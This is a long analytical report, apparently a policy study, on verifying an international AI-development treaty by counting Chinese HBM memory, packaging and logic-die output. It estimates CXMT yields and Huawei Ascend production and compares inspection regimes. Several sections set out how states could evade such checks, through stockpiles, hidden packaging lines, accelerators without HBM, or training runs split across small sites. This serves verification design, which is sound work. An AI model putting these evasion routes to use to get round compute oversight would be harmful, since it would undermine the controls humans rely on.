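In June 2026, when CXMT was still struggling with eight-die HBM3, Wang and colleagues thought the company might skip HBM3 because its customers wanted faster memory for 2027. Later reports fit that prediction. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, published on 1 September, described this as risk production, in which a factory starts making a product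 before fully proving the process. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were already testing the memory.

*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a late October Reuters report whose sources said that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributes the decision to go ahead at such yields to China's memory shortage. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised their accelerator prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory costs rose.

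The latest reports disagree about China's HBM production. On 25 November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. On 5 December, Morgan Stanley said that CXMT had started mass production of HBM3E in November with a yield of about 40%, according to *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026). Two days earlier, the Japanese bank Nomura had put the yield after final testing at only about 25%.

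The two banks may have measured different yields. If 40% of CXMT's dies work and 63% of its stacks do, the overall yield is 25%, and both banks are right. But Morgan Stanley's figure appears alongside a figure of about 70% for the Korean and American makers, and that 70% looks like an overall yield.

Morgan Stanley says CXMT aims for an HBM3E yield of 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) cites reports that Samsung and SK hynix started at 10% to 20% in 2024, though neither company publishes its yields. The comparison may overstate CXMT's progress, because a maker that accepts slower stacks can report a higher yield. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 in tests.

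### How many wafers CXMT will use for HBM

The table compares Wang and colleagues' HBM wafer estimates, used earlier, with CXMT's total capacity. The last two columns apply the two banks' yield figures, again assuming 550 dies per wafer and eight DRAM dies per stack. HBM3E dies may be larger, which would lower the figures in both columns.

| End of year | HBM wafers a month | All DRAM wafers a month | HBM share | Stacks a month at 25% overall yield | Stacks a month at 40% |
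|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% | 86,000 | 138,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% | 516,000 | 825,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% | 945,000 | 1,513,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% | 1,719,000 | 2,750,000 |

Wang and colleagues project that CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers will rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. The 2025 figure has the best support, because CXMT's listing documents show that ordinary memory brought in about 99% of its revenue that year, so little could have come from HBM. For later years, Wang and colleagues assume that CXMT's technology improves, that Chinese demand for accelerators keeps growing, and that the government pushes the company to give HBM more wafers than profit alone would justify.

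Two banks published yield estimates within two days of each other, and the output those estimates imply already differs by about 309,000 stacks a month at the end of 2026. At that rate, the difference would reach the looser detection goal of 1.5 million stacks in five months.

Morgan Stanley expects Chinese HBM3E to supply about 800,000 accelerators in 2027. That would take 8 million stacks, or about 670,000 a month, assuming eight stacks per accelerator and an 80% packaging yield. The monthly figure is between the table's two figures for the end of 2026. More than 80% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2027 would still lack domestic HBM, so the bank must expect total shipments of over 4 million.

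Company filings would have given a monitor little warning of this. CXMT's prospectus describes plans to spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) on production lines and research but doesn't mention HBM.

### The smaller makers and Huawei's own memory

Much less is known about the other companies that could supply HBM.

| Company | Main business | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| XMC | Contract chipmaking; YMTC controls it | Epoch AI assumes a tenth of CXMT's output, all for Huawei |
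| YMTC | Flash storage memory | No volume production by late November 2026, but long experience of bonding wafers |
| JHICC and SwaySure | DRAM | Epoch AI expects meaningful capacity by 2030 |
| Huawei | Designs accelerators | Ships its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer |

The figure for XMC is a modelling assumption. YMTC is the most capable of these companies in bonding. 林 reports that Samsung and SK hynix have licensed its wafer-bonding technology for their flash memory, and that Beijing is drafting export controls on the technology. YMTC plans to expand its capacity from about 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 500,000 in 2031. If it moved some of that capacity into DRAM, inspectors would have another large company to monitor.

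Huawei's memory is the hardest to trace. In February 2027 the company will present a paper on a custom HBM at a chip design conference in San Francisco. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*, the design has built-in memory controllers and five layers bonded together as whole wafers. It has 4,096 data connections, according to the paper's title, twice as many as HBM4. 凤凰网's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) infers that this memory is for Huawei's Ascend accelerators and that CXMT's HBM3E is a separate, standard product for other customers. The article gives no evidence for this split, but Wang and colleagues also expect Huawei and CXMT to have custom HBM.

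Bonding whole wafers would change the accounts inspectors keep. A maker that stacks separate dies can test them first and leave out the bad ones, but one that bonds wafers has to include them, and a single bad die ruins the stack unless the design has spare circuits. If four of the five layers are DRAM and 35% of the dies on each wafer work, only 1.5% of the stacks have four good DRAM dies (0.35⁴). If 90% of the dies work, 66% of the stacks do. The method therefore needs a much higher yield than Wang and colleagues estimate for CXMT's HBM wafers, or a design that tolerates defects.

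It would also leave inspectors no loose rejected dies to sample, since the bad dies end up inside failed stacks. Inspectors would have to count the wafers going into the bonder and test the stacks that come out.

### Packaging and stacking in China

Epoch AI considers packaging one of China's strengths. Decades of assembly work for foreign chip companies have given contractors such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian skill and scale. CXMT has worked with Tongfu on HBM for some time. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to find packaging easier than making the dies, partly because export controls cover fewer of the machines, but they still think CXMT and its partners are behind the leading memory makers. SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC and JCET set up together, is another contractor that inspectors would need to visit.

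Capacity figures are much scarcer for these contractors than for TSMC, but a rough calculation shows that they need very little capacity. With 26 packages per wafer, as for the largest CoWoS-S interposers, and an 80% packaging yield, 1.5 million accelerators a year would take about 6,000 wafers a month, under 5% of the capacity TSMC should have by the end of 2026. A few packaging lines, perhaps in a single medium-sized plant, could handle all of Huawei's output.

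HBM stacking capacity may be tighter. The opening of CXMT's own 17.1 billion yuan stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from the middle of 2026 to the end of that year. Until it opens, CXMT probably depends on contractors, including Tongfu and perhaps Peyton and Xinfeng, the two packaging and testing companies next to its Hefei fab. Inspectors starting now would have to track stacks through several companies. If CXMT moves the work to Shanghai, more of it will be in one place, but wafers will have to be shipped there from Hefei.

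A neighbouring plant run by Guanggang supplies most of the Hefei fab's bulk gases, so its delivery records would also give a rough check on how busy the fab is. However, the Hefei government built up this cluster of companies around CXMT, and one of its investment vehicles is CXMT's largest shareholder, with 21.67% before the stock market listing. Because the same government has influence over both companies, agreement between their records would be weaker evidence.

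### Where the memory for 2026's Ascends comes from

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the company's sources of memory. The accelerator counts below are Epoch's median estimates for 2026. The last column is calculated from each chip's speed, and the 910C's share is derived from the total of 880,000 H100-equivalents.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
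| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Only 16% of the units use Chinese HBM. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's plans, but half of it comes from another press report of how many 950PRs Huawei intends to ship, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

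Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of China's 13 million foreign stacks and subtracts the number that Huawei's 2024 and 2025 production would have used. That leaves about 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 of Huawei's 910C accelerators. If Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025, the remaining stockpile would be enough for 150,000 more. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative because it infers them from CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue.

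The 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM would need about 1.2 million stacks, allowing for failed packages. That is just over 1% of the roughly 91 million stacks the world makes in a year, so a journalist like Downing could fairly say that nobody in China makes HBM in volume. But it is 800 times the stricter detection goal of 1,500 stacks.

The timing and speed of the memory raise more doubts about Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. HBM3E stacks finished in November would mostly go into accelerators that ship in 2027, so the 2026 chips must use an earlier memory. Standard HBM3 is too slow, since the 950DT gets 4 TB a second from four stacks, or 1 TB a second from each, and an HBM3 stack delivers at most about 0.8 TB a second. Either Huawei already has a custom memory in production, perhaps at CXMT, or Epoch AI's figure is too high. A teardown of a 950DT should settle which is true.

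### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

For years after 2026, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the stockpile and smuggling. It starts with Wang and colleagues' wafer figures and adjusts them, as it did for 2026, for CXMT's gradual expansion and for production time. It then converts wafers to stacks, applies packaging losses, and assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers grow. For 2028, it estimates just under 1 million H100-equivalents, about 1% of what it expects from Nvidia.

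Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's. Nvidia's lead is therefore clear, but the estimate of Huawei's own output remains wide. Epoch AI also assumes that HBM limits production. If SMIC's wafers or the contractors' packaging capacity ran short first, Huawei would make fewer accelerators, so the figures are upper limits in that respect. Smuggled or slower memory would raise the total.

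The forecast for 2030 is much rougher. Epoch AI supposes that by the end of that year all Chinese makers will start a total of 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch AI assumes that all of Huawei's chips would be Ascend 980s. That chip has no published specifications, so Epoch AI guesses its speed and memory from the trend of earlier generations.

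Two million wafers is very high. Other estimates that Epoch AI cites go up to 1.4 million for the whole country, and Nomura puts CXMT's own target at about 600,000. If Huawei's output were proportional to the number of wafers, 1.4 million would support 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents. CXMT's 600,000 alone would support roughly 4 to 5 million, which seems a more reasonable starting point unless the smaller makers grow very quickly.

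### Why chip performance starts to matter more

Epoch AI splits the difference between Nvidia's output and Huawei's domestic output into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks because CXMT and XMC use more wafers and improve their yields, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows because its chips improve faster. Without EUV machines, SMIC can fit about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best process, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly half of TSMC's density through 2030.

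The reason Huawei trails Nvidia changes, but in the model, memory still limits how many Ascends Huawei can build in 2028. Counting Chinese HBM would therefore still track the scarce part.

But each memory stack would support more computing. The smaller 950DT provides about half an H100-equivalent with 96 GB of memory. Epoch AI's guess for the 980 works out to about four H100-equivalents with 384 GB, or twice as much computing per gigabyte. A detection goal measured in memory would therefore have to be half as large for the 980 as for the 950DT. Huawei could design chips with even less memory relative to their speed, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

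Counting packages would become misleading sooner. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, so an Ascend 970 in 2028 should have four times the performance of a 950. SMIC's next process is expected to be only 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Inspectors who counted only packages could see steady output while computing power quadrupled.

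### Stacking logic dies

For the years after that, Huawei plans to use a method it calls LogicFolding, which divides a circuit between two logic dies and joins them face to face with hybrid bonds. This fits more transistors into the same area and lets some signals take a short vertical path instead of crossing the whole die. Huawei wants to use this method to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, with layers that SMIC can make on its older machines.

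Huawei is using the method in phone chips first. It says the 2026 version fits 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one. It also reports 41% less power or a 13% higher peak speed, but a phone can't have both because they come from different settings. The first Ascend chip to use the method, the 990, is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman is expected to use stacked logic two years earlier, on a much denser process.

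Yield is a large part of the reason for the delay. Epoch AI starts with a 137-square-millimetre phone die that has a 70% yield and calculates the yield of larger dies with the same defect density. The table adds a 400-square-millimetre die, about the size of the 950's, and excludes bonding losses.

| Die area (mm²) | Dies that work | Pairs in which both work |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | 70% | 49% |
| 400 | 35% | 12% |
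| 800 | 12% | 1–2% |

Testing dies before bonding would avoid most of the loss in the last column, but LogicFolding relies most on machines that bond whole wafers.

Stacked logic would make it harder for inspectors to tell how much silicon a package contains. X-rays pass through silicon, so inspectors might have to view packages from the side or cut some open to see a second layer. A plant could also use real phone processor production as cover for having many hybrid bonders, so inspectors would have to check the size and design of the dies.

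### What the output could train

The table compares a year of Huawei's production with the looser example of a treaty limit on training, 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes a 100-day training run at 40% of peak speed, as the detection goals do. The comparison with Nvidia is of little use for assessing such a limit.

| Production | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Share of output needed for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
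| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ | More than all of it |
| 2026, all Ascends | 880,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 33% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 29% |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 4–6 × 10²⁸ | About 2% |

So about 1% of Nvidia's 2028 output is still enough for a run more than three times the looser limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. If weak software cut the chips to 25% of their peak speed, the run would still reach about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice that limit. Even the 120,000 H100-equivalents in the first row could reach the limit in about eight months.

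Reaching the stricter limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 0.03% of the 2028 output. Huawei planned to start shipping its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips, in the last quarter of 2026. One full system has the computing power of about 4,100 H100s and could exceed that limit in about a week.

These figures assume that a state puts the chips into a single run, which would be difficult at the scale of the looser limit. A run that size would need about 70 full SuperPoDs working together, and the companies that ordered the chips would have to go without. But the table leaves out all accelerators from earlier years.

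### If China accepts inspection

China would be hard to inspect, mainly because its industry is changing so quickly. CXMT has fabs in Hefei and Beijing and is building a site in Shanghai that could start more than 400,000 wafers a month when finished. Samsung and SK hynix also run memory plants in China. Inspectors would need access to all of these sites, to the smaller memory makers, and to the contractors that stack and package the chips.

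Yield would be the hardest variable to track. If CXMT raised its overall yield from 40% to 70% by mid-2027, it would gain about 620,000 stacks a month without starting more wafers. Retesting dies once a year would be far too infrequent, so inspectors would need to retest them monthly until the yield settled and follow each process change.

China would probably object most to revealing those yields, because the United States would learn from them how well its export controls are working and which machines to restrict next. China would therefore want a promise that inspectors' findings wouldn't guide new controls, and the United States may be unwilling to give one.

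Access to foreign HBM might be useful to offer in return, since China has already asked Washington to relax the controls on it. Stacks from SK hynix or Samsung would arrive with serial numbers and sales records, so they would be easier to count than CXMT's. China might also have less reason to rush its own production. However, it could accept the memory, keep expanding CXMT, and later leave the agreement with both the foreign stacks and the added capacity. Negotiators could reduce this risk by releasing the foreign memory in small batches, each tied to completed inspections.

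### If China stays outside

If China did not take part, the members could still monitor much of what crosses its border, including memory stacks, bonders and finished accelerators. Ledgers and registers would record what members' companies sold, and Samsung and SK hynix could report on their Chinese plants. Better records should reduce smuggling, which already matters. Epoch AI attributes 80,000 accelerators to memory smuggled in 2026, and that many would need about 400,000 stacks.

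Members could only estimate the rest from outside. Recent estimates of CXMT's yield differ by a factor of 1.6, and wafer forecasts add more uncertainty. If Huawei's true output for 2028 were anywhere from half to twice Epoch AI's estimate, it would be between 500,000 and 2 million H100-equivalents. Even the low end would be enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Members of an agreement that excluded China therefore could not claim to prevent training at that scale, however good their checks on memory and packaging were.

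Outside estimates would be accurate enough to judge whether the agreement still made sense for its members. Huawei's output looks small next to Nvidia's partly because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to quadruple between 2026 and 2028, and a production limit would stop that growth. If members held Nvidia to its 2026 level of 23 million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei's output would be about 4% of Nvidia's in 2028. By 2030 the figure would be roughly 20% if China's HBM grew only in line with CXMT's target, and 52% to 78% in Epoch AI's optimistic case.

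Members would be unlikely to accept a fixed limit under those conditions. They could agree in advance to review it once non-members' estimated output passed, say, 10% of their own. With Nvidia held at 23 million H100-equivalents, that threshold would be 2.3 million, more than twice the estimate for 2028. If the estimate of non-members' output were off by a factor of two, the review would shift by about a year, which members could probably tolerate.

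## Testing whether memory and packaging checks can replace logic-fab monitoring

Whether memory and packaging checks can replace logic-fab monitoring depends on which evasions they would miss and how much computing a treaty is meant to prevent. Published proposals differ a thousandfold on that amount, and all that describe production checks in detail include logic fabs.

### What the treaty drafts require

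Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a complete draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI argues that building superintelligent AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. The treaty would start with the United States and China and set four limits.

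| Limit | Level | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans larger training runs |
| Strict post-training threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Bans larger runs that train an existing model further |
| Monitored threshold | 10²² FLOP | Requires members to report larger runs in advance and get approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Cluster limit | 16 H100-equivalents, or the memory of 16 H100s (1,280 GB) | Allows larger groups of connected AI chips only in declared, monitored facilities |

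The treaty's technical body could exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology. The detection goal of about 1,500 memory stacks is based on the strict threshold.

The draft defines AI chips by their purpose, so leaving out HBM wouldn't exempt a chip. The cluster limit also counts memory of any kind. Twelve of Huawei's Atlas 350 cards, which don't appear to use true HBM, would exceed the memory limit, while it would take 38 to exceed the computing limit.

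Under Article VI, monitoring of chip production would start with fabrication and include HBM, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip until it was installed in a declared facility. If they couldn't track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body accepted its monitoring arrangements. The treaty's Executive Council could also cap annual production at a level that allowed for the replacement of old chips and modest expansion. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but selling chipmaking equipment, including packaging tools, would require the Council's unanimous agreement. They would normally refuse to sell either to non-members.

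The rule on halting production gives the United States and China a lot of power, because they would initially be the only members of the Council and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Under the rule as written, China could keep a Taiwanese plant shut by vetoing a finding that the plant's monitoring was acceptable, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese plant.

The draft also has a gap for stockpiles, because Article V requires members to declare their large clusters of AI chips within 120 days, but not their loose memory stacks or logic dies. The draft does ban salvaging parts from discarded chips without permission, which would help with memory taken from old accelerators.

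If monitoring proved infeasible, the paper's fallback is to ban all new AI chips. The version of the treaty published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes the same fallback, under which inspectors would still have to check that factories were making only other kinds of chips. A ban would therefore still require monitoring logic fabs.

Other proposals set looser limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, would ban it above 10²⁷ and require licences above 10²⁵. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production but only three include fab inspections. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concentrates on fabs. Its measures include watching for new fabs, restricting fab equipment and materials,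 inspecting fabs, and using satellite images and electricity data to confirm shutdowns.

### What verification researchers think

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that production tracking is sufficient today, largely because a logic fab for leading AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret. They don't show that a packaging line would be equally hard to hide, and the earlier estimate suggests that a line for 100,000 accelerators a year could fit in a warehouse. Their argument therefore gives little support to a treaty that checks only memory and packaging. Their analysis also omits consumer graphics processors, some of which could replace accelerators that use HBM.

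Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail before production tracking does. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for. Reaching the strict threshold takes only a few hundred H100s, so a state with hidden chips might not need any new ones.

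Barnett argues that governments should preserve the supply chain's concentration because it would be hard to restore. At a minimum, he wants them to let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept future verification. This could backfire, because controls that make foreign parts scarce give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry, as China is doing with HBM.

Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced AI chips, and they think governments could design and begin inspections of logic fabs within a year. They estimate that tracking raw materials and components would take one to three years. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the September 11 attacks. MIRI's *Summary* of their work recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly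 because the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more doubtful, warning that rival states may find it politically impossible to verify how leading-edge chips are made. Inspectors could learn the trade secrets that keep TSMC and Nvidia ahead, which the companies' governments would see as an economic and even military risk. However, the paper's main concern is proving that a chip has no hidden features, which would require inspectors to follow its design and manufacture closely. Counting finished dies would reveal much less, though it could still expose yields and customers' orders.

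Most of these authors agree that governments could monitor chip production, but their views aren't independent. MIRI staff wrote several of the works, and Koopmanschap and Barten take much of their system from Scher and colleagues. None of the works compares a monitoring system that includes logic fabs with one that doesn't.

### Three regimes against five evasions

The table makes that comparison. Its ratings are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and they assume that inspectors have good access to every declared plant of the relevant kind.

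| Evasion | Memory and packaging only | Logic fabs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted DRAM line | Good: wafer sampling finds HBM dies, and packaging plants notice stacks without records | Fair: inspectors can't see the memory, but new accelerators still need new logic dies | Good: the cheat has to hide both memory and dies |
| Stockpile from before the agreement | Fair: old stacks bypass the memory accounts but still need packaging | Poor: stockpiled dies left the fab before counting began | Fair: a cheat with old stacks and old dies has to evade only the packaging checks |
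| Accelerator without HBM | Poor: some designs need neither HBM nor advanced packaging | Good: every design needs logic dies | Good: the die count covers what the other checks miss |
| Hidden packaging line | Fair: stacks go missing from the ledger, unless they were never in it | Fair: the die count limits total output but doesn't show where the dies go | Good: dies and stacks both fail to arrive at declared plants |
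| Domestic chain outside inspection | Poor: inspectors see none of its stacks or packages | Poor: inspectors see none of its dies, though its fab would be the hardest part to hide | Poor: both sets of checks cover only declared plants |

Combining the two regimes works better than either alone against a hidden packaging line. In the other rows, the combination only matches the better of the two. The main advantage of having both is that a cheat can't escape detection by choosing an evasion that only one of them would catch.

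Stockpiles are a realistic threat because Huawei has already obtained both dies and memory in bulk. Barnett also warns that governments may stockpile computing hardware if they expect a ban. Negotiators could remove much of this risk by adding loose dies to the opening inventory of memory stacks proposed earlier.

### What a second layer adds

Harack and colleagues give a simple formula for combining two independent checks. The chance of evading both is the chance of evading the first multiplied by the chance of evading the second. Suppose memory and packaging checks have a 60% chance of detecting a violation and logic-fab checks have a 50% chance. These figures are purely illustrative. A cheat then evades the first set of checks 40% of the time and the second 50% of the time:

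chance of detection = 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%

Adding logic-fab inspections therefore raises the chance of detection by 20 percentage points. The gain is smaller if the two sets of checks tend to fail for the same reasons. In the worst case, the fab inspectors miss every violation that the memory and packaging inspectors miss, and the chance of detection stays at 60%.

If a state makes its own dies and memory and packages them at plants that no inspector visits, neither logic-fab monitoring nor memory and packaging checks would detect the violation. If half of all violations used such an undeclared chain, the two layers together would detect 40% of violations, compared with 30% for memory and packaging checks alone. The real figure could be lower, because a state that knew how the system worked would use an undeclared chain whenever it could.

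Other kinds of evidence would help more against an undeclared chain than at declared plants. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three largely independent ways to detect violations. They designed these for large-scale uses of AI chips, but a whistleblower could also report a secret factory. If the three together had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, they would raise detection from 80% to 86% at declared plants and from zero to 30% for an undeclared chain. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

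A second layer also causes more false alarms. If each layer wrongly raised an alarm in 5% of inspection periods, at least one would do so in nearly 10%. Inspectors could act only when both raised an alarm, but they would then catch only 30% of real violations at declared plants (0.6 × 0.5). They would do better to treat an alarm from one layer as a reason to look more closely at the other layer's records.

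### Cost and political acceptability

The next table compares the regimes on practical grounds. The entries for governments are guesses from their industries' interests, not statements of policy.

| | Memory and packaging only | Logic fabs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusiveness | Exposes memory yields and customers' orders | Exposes output and yields at the most secretive plants | Exposes all of these |
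| Cost | High: two industries, including ordinary DRAM fabs | Lower: fewer sites | Highest |
| Start-up time | Quick for stacks and packages, over six months for full memory accounts | Under a year at best | Can start in stages |
| South Korea | Puts much of the burden on its largest chipmakers | Affects mainly Samsung's contract chipmaking | Shares the burden more evenly |
| Taiwan | Spares TSMC's logic fabs but not its packaging plants | Opens the plants it most wants to protect | Opens both kinds of plant |
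| United States | Leaves some Chinese accelerators uncounted | Covers SMIC but misses stockpiled dies | Gives the best view of China but opens more US plants |
| China | Exposes CXMT's yields | Exposes SMIC's yields | Exposes both |

Leaving out logic fabs would save less money than it might seem, because 20 logic fabs would need about as many resident inspectors as 20 packaging sites, and the memory factories would need inspectors too. The memory inspectors would also have to sample ordinary DRAM lines. By the end of 2026, the four largest DRAM makers should be able to start roughly seven times as many wafers a month as the world's advanced logic fabs supplied in 2025. Sampling is cheap, so monitoring memory wouldn't cost seven times as much as monitoring logic fabs, but the number of wafers weakens the argument that memory is a small industry to watch.

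The number of logic fabs to inspect could also grow. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 in 2024, and TSMC alone is building many more plants. A treaty covering every fab that could make a useful accelerator would also have to include some older ones.

Inspectors could start counting HBM stacks almost immediately, because memory makers already keep serial numbers and shipping records. But inspections could take longer to become reliable, because inspectors would need more than two quarters to follow one batch of HBM from blank wafer to finished stack.

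South Korea might object to the treaty's institutions more than to the inspections. SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM, yet under Scher and colleagues' draft, South Korea would start without a vote on the Council that decides how inspections work. The Council could expand or invite other members to its discussions, and a permanent seat for South Korea seems reasonable in exchange for access to its memory factories.

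Taiwan needs a different arrangement because many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. The hardest question would be whether to admit Chinese inspectors, since TSMC's fabs are commercially and strategically valuable. Taiwan would probably accept inspectors from a neutral body more readily, but China might not trust their findings.

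Harack and colleagues propose ways to introduce this kind of scrutiny gradually. Third parties could carry out the first inspections and hand over to rival states' inspectors later. A state could also submit an encrypted record of its sensitive plants and reveal parts of it over time, or when someone challenged a particular entry. This would let China commit to a list of packaging lines without immediately telling the United States where they all were, but a false entry might go unnoticed until someone asked to see it.

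The United States and China may still refuse. Barnett considers this one of the main obstacles to any agreement, but also one of the more reversible. He points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Each already had an arsenal that could destroy the other. Neither the United States nor China appears to see advanced AI as a comparable danger today.

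### The case for leaving logic fabs out

Memory and packaging monitors can focus on products used almost entirely for AI, while most advanced logic wafers are used for other products. Inspectors could also avoid the plants whose secrets governments most want to protect. If monitoring TSMC's fabs were what prevented an agreement, a treaty that excluded them would be better than no treaty.

This argument works best for a limit as loose as 10²⁷ FLOP. A state that used Atlas 350s to avoid HBM would need about 410 MW for a training run of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW if nobody has tried to hide them. The other checks would therefore have a good chance of detecting evasion on that scale even if nobody counted the logic dies.

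### The case for keeping them in

If a treaty's inspectors counted only HBM and advanced packages, companies and governments would have an incentive to design accelerators that use neither. Huawei has already moved partly in this direction with the 950PR, because HBM was scarce. Packaging inspectors might still find that chip, but they would miss a design like Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which doesn't use advanced packaging. Of the three checkpoints, only logic fabs handle every design.

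Other checks would be unlikely to make up for this at the strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the run would take only about 0.4 MW, far too little for satellites to pick out. Even the looser limit is less safe than it looks, because a state could divide the 410 MW among more than 40 sites of under 10 MW each. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, inspectors can't count on finding one enormous data centre.

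Logic fabs are also the hardest part of the supply chain to build in secret. If inspectors stopped monitoring them, a violator could get logic dies from a known fab and would have to hide only memory production and packaging.

This case is stronger, at least for a strict limit. But it doesn't require inspectors to examine every step inside a logic fab.

### A lighter check on logic fabs

Scher and colleagues leave monitoring methods to a future annex, so their treaty could allow less intrusive monitoring at logic fabs than at memory and packaging plants. Inspectors could stay out of the production area and photograph a random sample of finished wafers, at a resolution that shows the size and layout of the dies but not individual transistors. Many accelerator dies are much larger than phone dies, and their blocks of arithmetic units should make them recognisable, but inspectors would need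 to examine large graphics processors more closely.

The sample size depends on the treaty's limit. At the yields used in the earlier H100 example, 290,000 H100s take about 7,700 wafers, or 0.23% of the advanced logic wafers that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. If a state hid those 7,700 wafers among wafers declared as other products, inspectors would need to photograph about 1,300 random wafers a year, worldwide, for a 95% chance of finding one. Photographing them would be cheap and would reveal little about how the fabs work.

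The strict limit is much harder to verify, because 290 H100s take only about eight wafers. If all eight passed through in one month, inspectors would have to photograph about 87,000 wafers, nearly a third of that month's total, for the same chance of detection. They would need automatic cameras on the production lines, and fabs would have to trust that the cameras recorded nothing else.

In both cases, inspectors would need a complete list of wafers to choose from, as they would at a DRAM fab. They would also have to follow declared accelerator dies to the packaging plant, or to the circuit-board assembler if the design doesn't need advanced packaging. Photographs wouldn't reveal dies stockpiled before the agreement or wafers from an undeclared fab.
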